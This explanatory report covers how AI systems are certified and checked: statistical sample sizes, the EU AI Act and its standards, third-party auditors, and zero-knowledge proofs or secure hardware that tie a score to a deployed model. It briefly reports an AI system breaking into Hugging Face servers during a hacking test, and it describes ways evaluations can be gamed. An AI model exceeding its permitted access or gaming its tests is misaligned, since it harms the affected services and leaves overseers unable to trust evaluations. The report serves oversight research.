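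The example contains no measurements. Levy and Perl describe the steps a developer would follow, but they don't report a set of photographs, a sample size, a failure rate, or whether any brake passed. They call it a "structured proof-of-concept" and leave certification of a real system to future work, which would be reasonable if they didn't also present the example as validating the method's statistical properties under realistic conditions. That validation would require data.

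### The sample size for one in a billion

Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a threshold of 1 in a billion requires at 99% confidence. They don't give the answer. If $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error, here 1%, then setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \alpha$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2} = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

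In gRoMA, $n$ is the number of photographs, and each photograph needs its own set of altered copies. At a million photographs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

Part of the trouble is the inequality itself, which Levy and Perl call "notoriously conservative". It has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including ones that vary wildly. If each trial simply passes or fails, and none fail, the zero-failure formula needs far fewer trials:

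| Failure rate to rule out, 99% confidence | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples by the zero-failure formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,026 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

At a million trials a second, the number of trials in the bottom right-hand corner would take 77 minutes to run. If some trials fail, a tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is also exact for pass-or-fail results. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify control policies that software has learned by trial and error. Calculating the interval doesn't involve fitting a curve, but the trials must be independent.

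Even with a better formula, the tester would need about 4.6 billion photographs of separate scenes, because altered copies of one photograph aren't independent trials.

RoMA needs only about 1,000 copies of each photograph because it relies on the fitted curve. The highest of 1,000 scores from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, while a failure rate of 1 in a billion corresponds to a cut-off at 6, so the tester has no data in between. The bell curve also can't be exactly right in that range, because it has no upper limit and confidence scores stop at 100%.

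Suppose that 1 change in 100,000 triggers a confident mistake because of a quirk in the network, while all the other scores fit the curve perfectly. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of including no such change. RoMA could then report a failure rate of 1 in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

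Even if the curve's shape were exactly right, estimating its average and width from 1,000 copies would leave a failure rate of 1 in a billion uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. RoMA's score includes no margin for this uncertainty.

Testers can study rare failures without extrapolating so far beyond the data. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses *multi-level splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, a tester might find that 1 in 10 changes to an input raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer above 20%, that 1 in 10 of those raises it above 25%, and so on up to 60%. The tester observes each of the nine steps, and multiplying their rates gives 1 in a billion.

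Another approach combines sampling with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary programs. In the paper's example, a proof settles 99.43% of the inputs in one step. The tester then samples only from the remainder, where each run is 176 times as informative. The tool requires the frequency of each input and works on programs that take whole numbers, so it wouldn't help with a camera's network yet.

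### Failures outside the score

gRoMA discards misclassified photographs before it starts. The network in its 2023 test got 93.7% of ordinary photographs right, so it was wrong about 1 in 16, but every category scored above 99.5%. If an emergency brake missed a pedestrian in a clear, unaltered photograph, that photograph would never enter the calculation. This is easy to fix. If gRoMA gave each misclassified photograph a score of zero, the network's overall score would drop to roughly 93%.

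The units don't match either, because the brake's target is per hour of operation and gRoMA measures failures per altered photograph. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each picture had an independent 1 in a billion chance of failure, one would fail about every 9,300 hours, which is 108,000 times the target rate. A real brake would probably do better, because it can compare several pictures and because most pictures contain no pedestrian in danger, though pictures taken moments apart tend to fail together. Converting one rate into the other requires a model of all these factors, which Levy and Perl don't provide.

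Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks. That is reasonable when the concern is a scratched lens, but less so for chatbots, which people try to jailbreak. RoMA also needs a confidence score for every possible answer. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories provides these scores, but a chatbot that writes free text has no short list of answers to score. Levy and Perl leave general-purpose models as an open problem, along with fairness and explaining a system's decisions.

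The researchers list many limits. Industry has not adopted RoMA or gRoMA, so nobody knows how well they would work in practice. An authority might choose an $\varepsilon$ that leaves out the real hazards, and the certificate wouldn't apply to conditions outside it. A car would therefore need a monitor that detects such conditions, for example extreme weather, and brings the car to a safe state. Hoeffding's inequality could also cause a safe system to fail certification, and there is always some chance, $\alpha$, of certifying an unsafe one.

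### Keeping the threshold separate from the measurement

The first stage doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could set the share of cases that an eye-screening device must catch and the patients it must work for, and a tester could then count how many cases it catches. This would have avoided the problem in the IDx-DR trial, where the thresholds depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit. Patients could dispute the required share before the trial, and the company couldn't lower it after a bad result. A second tester could check the same claim on new patients.

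Levy and Perl report that no major jurisdiction has yet set failure rates in this way. They expect setting them to be especially hard for decisions people used to make by instinct, such as who gets treated first in an emergency, because these decisions have no agreed failure rate and no accident record to derive one from.

The authority would still have to ask testers what they can measure before it sets the failure rate. If a brake may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, a tester needs 46,050 independent scenes without a miss for 99% confidence, which is expensive but feasible. If the authority sets the rate at 1 in a billion, developers will either get no certificates or get them by relying on a fitted curve to estimate very rare failures.

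## The European AI Act: required accuracy without a required number

Levy and Perl cite the EU's AI Act as a law that requires robustness without setting a number. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, also requires accuracy without setting a minimum. The same articles apply to software that sorts job applications and software that reads medical images, and each maker decides how accurate its own product has to be.

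### How the Act works

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, cars and aircraft, and covers AI that is a product under those laws or a safety component in one. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *European AI Standards* that 10% to 20% of EU AI companies make high-risk systems. The paint-scratch detector in TÜV AUSTRIA's example would probably not count as high-risk, because scratched paint doesn't endanger anyone.

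The Act states in general terms what a high-risk system has to achieve. Technical standards describe how to achieve it and how to show it. Before the system goes on sale, it undergoes a *conformity assessment*, a check against the requirements.

Makers don't have to follow the standards, but they have a strong reason to. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone proves otherwise. A maker who doesn't follow it has to show compliance without that presumption.

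The assessor depends on the type of system:

| System | Place in the Act | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Annex III | The maker |
| Software that identifies people by their faces | Annex III, biometrics | The maker, if it follows harmonised (officially cited) standards in full; otherwise an outside body |
| Eye-screening device | Annex I, Section A | Normally an outside body, under medical device law |
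| Driverless car or aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Authorities under vehicle or aviation law, which will adopt the Act's requirements later |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes clear that only biometric systems, among the uses in Annex III, can need assessment by an outside body. Makers of hiring and exam-marking software assess their own products. The regulation adds that a product containing high-risk AI doesn't automatically need an outside assessor if the law for that product lets the maker rely on harmonised standards.

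General-purpose models have separate rules. A chatbot becomes high-risk when somebody sells it for one of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants.

### What makers have to do about accuracy

Three articles of the Act matter most for testing. Article 9 requires makers to identify risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to its purpose. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which makers must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it.

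None of the three articles gives a minimum score, a confidence level or a number of test cases. Suppose two companies sell software that picks out applicants who meet a job's written requirements. One sets a threshold of finding 95% of qualified applicants, and the other sets 70%. If 200 qualified people apply, the first product wrongly rejects about 10 of them and the second about 60. Both companies could comply if each can defend its threshold as appropriate.

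The declaration is still useful, because an employer can compare the two figures and buy the better product. But a company that found 95 of 100 qualified applicants in its test could declare 95%, although the true rate might be from about 89% to 98%. The other company may also have tested on easier applications. The applicants, who are harmed by a wrong rejection, don't normally see the instructions.

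### The standards in late 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has more than 300 experts and was originally due to finish by April 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers *quality management*, which is how a company organises its work, controls changes and keeps records. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, so companies that follow it now benefit from the presumption. Good procedures make a good product more likely, but a company could follow them all and still sell hiring software that misses 30% of qualified applicants.

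ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that even this standard did not get enough support when national standards bodies voted on the draft in January 2026, and that they submitted 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC had already decided to speed up the work. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes this first vote can skip the final one, and the committee deals with any comments in the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

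The accuracy standard is much further behind. In February 2026 the committee was about to send the Commission a draft covering both accuracy and robustness. By July a document on transparency had that draft's number, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) did not include accuracy in its list of major drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, now lists accuracy as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026. The committee may well be reusing the earlier text, so it didn't necessarily start again on that date.

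These are the documents that bear most directly on testing ("pr" marks a European draft):

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including how to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | Separate projects since August 2026 |
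| prEN 18283 | Measures of bias | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Metrics for data quality, including representativeness | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation methods for computer vision | Draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation methods and metrics for language processing | Draft in July 2026 |

Several of these documents contain metrics or test methods, but none of their published descriptions mentions a minimum score. Work in progress is confidential, so a minimum score could still appear. One seems unlikely in the accuracy standard, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as not specific to any sector.

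Outsiders may also have to pay to read the finished standards. Kilian and colleagues give a typical price of €100 to €300 each, so the roughly 35 items in the committee's programme could cost between €3,500 and €10,500. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and must be freely accessible. That December, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission to protect their copyright. The outcome of the lawsuit matters for verifiable testing because anyone checking a maker's claim of compliance needs to know what the standard requires.

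### The Digital Omnibus and the new deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Six days before the first date, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was due to the lack of standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

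A system already on the market before the new requirements apply to it can stay on sale without meeting them until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch hiring software in November 2027, make only small changes, and avoid the accuracy rules for years.

The delay addresses one of the main complaints in the study by Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the language-model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They found that companies needed at least 12 months to implement the standards but would have only about six. Companies now have more than 13 months between the citation of the quality management standard and the first deadline. The accuracy standard is still a draft, and the Commission would have had to cite it by 2 December 2026 to give makers of hiring software 12 months.

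The study also found high annual costs, unclear requirements, and overlaps between the Act and older product rules. According to Kilian and colleagues, large companies dominate the standards committees, and American technology and consulting firms are often the majority. Small companies can rarely spare the staff to take part. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, and the organisations interviewed expected to pay for compliance themselves. The organisations' answers are good evidence that the rules are hard to follow, but weaker evidence about whether the rules are worth the cost.

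### Why the standards are hard to write

Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of writing repeatable tests for AI systems. A standard has to describe a test well enough for two laboratories to run it separately and get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Fixing the random settings and software versions makes outputs more repeatable in the laboratory, but may not reproduce how the system runs for customers. They suggest that laboratories should reproduce a measured property, such as the error rate, rather than every output. The standard then has to specify how much variation is acceptable, including whether accuracy measurements of 91% at one laboratory and 93% at another count as consistent.

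Another difficulty is that makers often use data that other people collected and documented poorly. A standard that required full control over all data would stop legitimate products, but a standard that ignored data would miss a common cause of failure. Bisconti and Galisai recommend stricter controls for riskier systems.

They also consider current evaluation methods immature, because a small change in the data can sharply reduce performance and because bias depends on the setting. Models change after release, so a standard also has to specify which changes need a full reassessment and which need only monitoring.

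The last problem is that AI is usually one part of a larger system. A program that predicts machine breakdowns does little harm by itself. The danger depends on whether maintenance staff believe its warnings, and on what they do after a run of false alarms. A general AI standard can't cover all the ways people might respond to a system.

### Whether the law should require more

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms criticised the draft Act in 2023 for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They argued that this creates false trust in systems that nobody has properly assessed. They want the law to require the three elements that became the core of TÜV AUSTRIA's audit: a defined domain, a minimum performance and a test on fresh random cases. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells such audits, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

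They object in particular to the rules on data. Calling a test set "sufficiently representative" means little, they argue, unless it is a random sample from a defined domain, drawn after training has finished. Representative training data can't guarantee fair results either, because training doesn't give every example equal influence on the model. They are right that only a test of the finished model can show whether it treats people fairly, but the data rule is still a sensible precaution against mistakes that TÜV AUSTRIA's own auditors have found, such as using data from too few countries.

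The defence of the Act is that a general law can't set useful numbers. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a miss rate acceptable in a program that moderates online comments would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for the methods and separate *sector profiles* for the numbers. A clinical profile, for example, would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of prevalence, while a railway profile would use the same family of tests with different limits.

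One number clearly can't serve every system. The IDx-DR trial aimed for 85% sensitivity, but a car that noticed only 85% of pedestrians would be dangerous. A legal limit of 1 miss in 10,000 would keep IDx-DR off the market. In hiring, even measuring the miss rate can be difficult, because an employer doesn't find out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

However, Nessler and colleagues want each maker to derive and test its own number rather than meet a single one, and a general law can require that for hiring software and medical devices alike. Article 9 of the Act already makes the maker set thresholds before testing, but the Act doesn't require a domain that someone can sample from, test cases drawn after training, or a stated confidence level. None of these three depends on the sector, so the critics have the better argument here. Even Bisconti and Galisai would let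 general standards require confidence intervals and a test environment where third parties can rerun the tests.

Leaving the numbers to sector rules works only if those rules contain numbers, and so far most don't. The American rules for eye-screening devices set no minimum sensitivity, the British law on self-driving vehicles gives no failure rate, and aviation's numerical limits don't cover the software. Kilian and colleagues found in 2025 that most sectors had no established AI standards of their own. Healthcare and road vehicles had some, and one for aviation was in preparation.

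The Omnibus moves further towards sector rules by taking machinery out of the Act's direct reach and requiring the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act. Neither change requires anyone to set a failure rate. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a general authority and a sector authority may each assume that the other is responsible for a control, and the same could easily happen with thresholds.

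The claim about false trust is harder to judge. Nessler and colleagues offer no evidence of how much passing a conformity assessment increases buyers' trust in a system. Documentation can also be useful, as it is in aviation, but aviation's requirements are far more detailed than the Act's, and aviation regulators check the evidence.

Employers that use hiring software must obey discrimination law, but no sector regulator approves their selection methods in advance, so there is no obvious place for a sector threshold. The software's maker also assesses its own product. The general accuracy standard may therefore be the only rule that could require a proper statistical test of hiring software. Its drafters could let each maker set the minimum accuracy and still require a defined group of applicants, fresh cases and a confidence level alongside the declared score.

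## Who checks the tester: outside assessors and proof that the tested system is the one in use

Under the AI Act, a company that makes hiring software assesses its own product. Even if a standard required fresh cases and a confidence level, job applicants would have to take the company's word for the score. A *third-party assessor* is an organization that tests or audits a system it neither makes nor buys. In 2025 and 2026, governments, companies and campaigners in the United States and Britain started or proposed several schemes for using such assessors. Many of these schemes are for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models.

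An outside assessor doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most serious sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Because the law largely lets employers decide whether their software is covered, nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking it.

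### California's law and the White House accord

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for *independent verification organizations*, AI auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

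SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an auditor. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

An early version of the California bill gave developers a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified their product. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. This reduces the risk that the scheme protects companies more than the public.

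The legislature also removed the part that dealt most directly with testing. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft in which a state commission would have published safety standards. Assessors would have judged whether a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose and for the people it affected. The final law has no such standards. An earlier draft also defined an audit as a check on whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety and reliability. In the final law, an audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

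On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

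The outside auditor's job is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But the company decides what it intends. If it intends its monitoring to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, monitoring that catches half meets this standard.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The objection is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

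### Who chooses and pays the assessor

SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the assessor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor who finds serious faults may still not get next year's contract, and so has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate.

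Even a non-profit assessor can need help from the company whose models it is investigating. In 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an AI system that used OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Few assessors could afford to repeat the work without similar help, though METR's reliance on OpenAI doesn't show that its findings were wrong.

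The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

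The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. The rechecks may have mattered just as much, and they were possible because the pollution in smoke can be measured and the law set a limit for it. Before anyone can recheck a test of an AI system in the same way, someone has to define what to measure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so companies could no longer choose a lenient one. But a company that expects a bad result has little reason to join a voluntary scheme unless customers or the law require it.

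### What assessors may see and publish

An assessor who can only send questions to a chatbot, as any customer can, won't see versions the company hasn't released or the results of tests it ran but didn't publish. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out steps to support a market in outside assessment. It lists access to information among the market's main problems, along with quality, skills and innovation.

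Some recent proposals would place assessors inside AI companies, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. These assessors could see much more than a customer does. But unless the law required the arrangement, a company could choose not to renew its agreement with an assessor whose reports it disliked.

Companies also want to keep confidential information out of published reports, but redactions are hard for outsiders to judge because they can't see what is missing. A sensible regulatory proposal from Anthropic, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would give the evaluator access to the company's most capable models and the unredacted version of its risk report. After reading the report, the evaluator would publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with the main claims. SB 813's weaker rule requires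 a verification organization to send the state a yearly report on its methods and, if it redacts anything, to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The organization doesn't have to publish its audit results.

In Mascellino's list of the White House accord's four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, with no mention of the public. A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential in September 2026, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

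Some outside assessors help with a company's testing instead of checking its claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one use of assessors as adding expertise or staff to a developer's own testing. That can make a product safer, but a reader who sees "tested by outside experts" can't tell whether the experts checked the company's work or helped do it.

### Auditing a company's management

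Many business customers ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard covers an *AI management system*, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does these things.

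The standard behind the certificate, like the European standard on quality management, sets no maximum failure rate for any product. A hospital can learn something from the certificate about how the maker of an eye-screening device would respond to a complaint, but not how many patients with eye disease the device misses.

The audits under SB 813 and the accord have much the same limit, because they examine controls. Checking controls is still worthwhile, since an auditor might discover that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts, which a test of the model alone would never reveal. But a buyer who needs a failure rate also needs a test of the product. Desai describes a joint offering from an American accountants' body and an AI certification company that pairs an established audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

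Controls are preferred partly because product tests are hard to design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still very difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without solving either problem.

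### Public tests, on the model of cryptography

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort and now runs an AI company, wants the government to test the product and publish the results. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish a set of frontier-model evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy a system unless it came with evidence of what the tester checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. This is close to a verifiable test, but somebody also has to set the threshold.

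The precedent is FIPS 140, the American standard for *cryptographic modules*, the components that encrypt data. NIST has run a validation programme for them since 1995. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the certificate names the exact version. A maker who changes the module can't simply apply the old certificate to the new version. Because federal agencies have to buy validated modules, makers have a strong reason to take part.

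The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's advice about a headache has no single right answer to check it against. When a module encrypts a given message with a given key, only one output is right, so any laboratory can check it. Taylor's examples of successful checking are mathematical proofs, which have the same advantage as encryption.

Taylor also answers the objection that publishing a test helps people evade it. Cryptographic algorithms remain secure even though they are public. The same openness works for test methods but not for test questions, because a question is nearly useless after a model has trained on it. A public programme could publish its methods, thresholds and past questions, and draw new questions for each test.

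### When the tested model isn't the one in use

Even if a trustworthy assessor has tested a chatbot properly and published everything, customers still need to know that the chatbot they are using is the one the assessor tested.

A company can test one version and release another. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, came second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The site later tested the version Meta had released to the public, which came 32nd.

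The tested system can also differ from the public one by design. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), they may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testing these versions is a good way to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but it can't measure how often the public version gives harmful answers.

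The same model can behave differently depending on how a request reaches it. Companies that rent out access to a model sometimes store its parameters less precisely to save money, which can change its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services with those from the original Llama models that Meta had published, and found measurable differences in 11 of the services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company accidentally sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the requests to that model.

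Gao and colleagues could run their comparison because anyone can download the Llama models. With a secret model, an assessor has no public copy to compare against. A dishonest company could also detect the assessor's questions and send them to a better model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

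Cryptography offers a way to check a secret model. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, secret parameters achieved a stated score on a public set of test cases.

First the developer publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from all the model's parameters and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, but changing even one of them would produce a different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two models with the same code, so the developer can't swap the model later without anyone noticing.

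The developer then runs the model on the test cases and records every step of the arithmetic. Checking each step would take as long as running the model and would reveal the parameters. The proof avoids both problems by encoding all the steps in a few polynomials and checking those at one random point. Proof systems differ in the details, but a small example shows the idea.

Suppose the whole calculation consists of two multiplications, $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $4 \times 5 = 20$. The developer finds a formula for the first factors, $A(x) = 2x$, which gives 2 when $x = 1$ and 4 when $x = 2$. In the same way, $B(x) = 2x + 1$ gives the second factors, 3 and 5, and $C(x) = 14x - 8$ gives the answers, 6 and 20. If both multiplications are right, $A(x)B(x) - C(x)$ is zero at $x = 1$ and at $x = 2$, so it has to be a multiple of $(x-1)(x-2)$. Here the multiplier is 4:

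$$2x(2x+1) - (14x - 8) = 4(x-1)(x-2)$$

Now suppose the developer falsely claims that $4 \times 5 = 21$. The formula for the answers becomes $C(x) = 15x - 9$, and the left side is no longer a multiple of $(x-1)(x-2)$. If the verifier picks $x = 10$, the left side is 279 and the right side is 72 times the developer's multiplier. A multiplier of 4 gives 288, so the verifier catches the lie. A multiplier of 3.875 would have hidden it, but only at $x = 10$. The developer must therefore commit to all the formulas, including the multiplier, before learning which $x$ the verifier will use.

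A real model needs far more steps, but one random check is still enough. With a trillion multiplications, the two sides of a false equation could agree at no more than about 2 trillion values of $x$. The verifier chooses from roughly $10^{76}$ values, so the chance that a false equation passes is negligible. Random terms in the formulas keep the checked values from revealing the parameters. Further equations show that each step uses the results of earlier ones, that the parameters match the commitment, and that the developer counted the correct answers properly.

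The result is a short file that lets anyone check that the model behind this commitment got, say, 94 of these 100 cases right. The developer can later use the same commitment to prove that an answer to a customer came from the tested model.

### What the proofs cost

A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced proofs for full runs of language models with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The same kind of chip can complete the run itself in about a second or less, so the proof needs very roughly a thousand times as much computing. The strongest chatbots are probably much larger than these models.

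If each proof covers one reply and takes 15 minutes, one machine would need 125 days to prove all 12,000 replies in AILuminate's official test. A large company could split that work among many machines, but proving every reply to the public would be infeasible because the biggest chatbots have more than a billion users.

Sampling makes the amount of computation more manageable. Suppose a company commits to each reply as it sends it, and an auditor later picks replies at random and demands proofs. By the zero-failure formula, 299 valid proofs would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 reply in 100 came from a different model. At 15 minutes each, one machine could produce those proofs in about three days. The auditor would almost certainly catch a company that used a cheaper model for a tenth of its customers, but probably not one that used it for 1 reply in 10,000.

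The proofs also need whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to round the model's parameters, which changes the model slightly. Either the company serves the rounded version to customers, or someone has to check that the rounding doesn't change the answers much.

### Secure hardware

A method that needs less computation relies on a special processor with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to run safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, in a setup designed for developers and auditors who don't trust each other.

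The developer and the auditor first agree on a program that will run the test. When the sealed area starts, the processor calculates a code from the loaded program, much like the commitment to a model, and both sides use it to check that this is the program they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them. The program runs the test and reports the score, and the processor signs a statement that links the score to the codes for the program, the model and the questions. The signature uses a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for, so anyone can check it. A customer can later ask the company's server for a similar statement to see whether the server is running the same model.

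Running a chatbot in a sealed area would help MLCommons keep AILuminate's official prompts secret, because the chatbot's developer would never see them.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that turning on the protection slowed most ordinary language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. With so little slowdown, a company could protect every reply instead of proving a few hundred.

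In return, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its protection against tampering. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a stolen signing key, someone could sign false statements about what a machine is running. This matters more for audits than for most other uses, because the company under test often owns the machine. Running the test in somebody else's data centre would reduce the risk. A zero-knowledge proof stays convincing even if the developer controls all the hardware.

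### Committing to the model before choosing the cases

Both methods prove only that a particular model got a particular score on particular cases. If all the cases are sharp photographs of eyes, the proof will be valid, but the device may still fail in a clinic with a bad camera. A developer could also train a model on a public test set and then prove that it scores 100%, or test 20 versions in private and publish a proof only for the one that passed.

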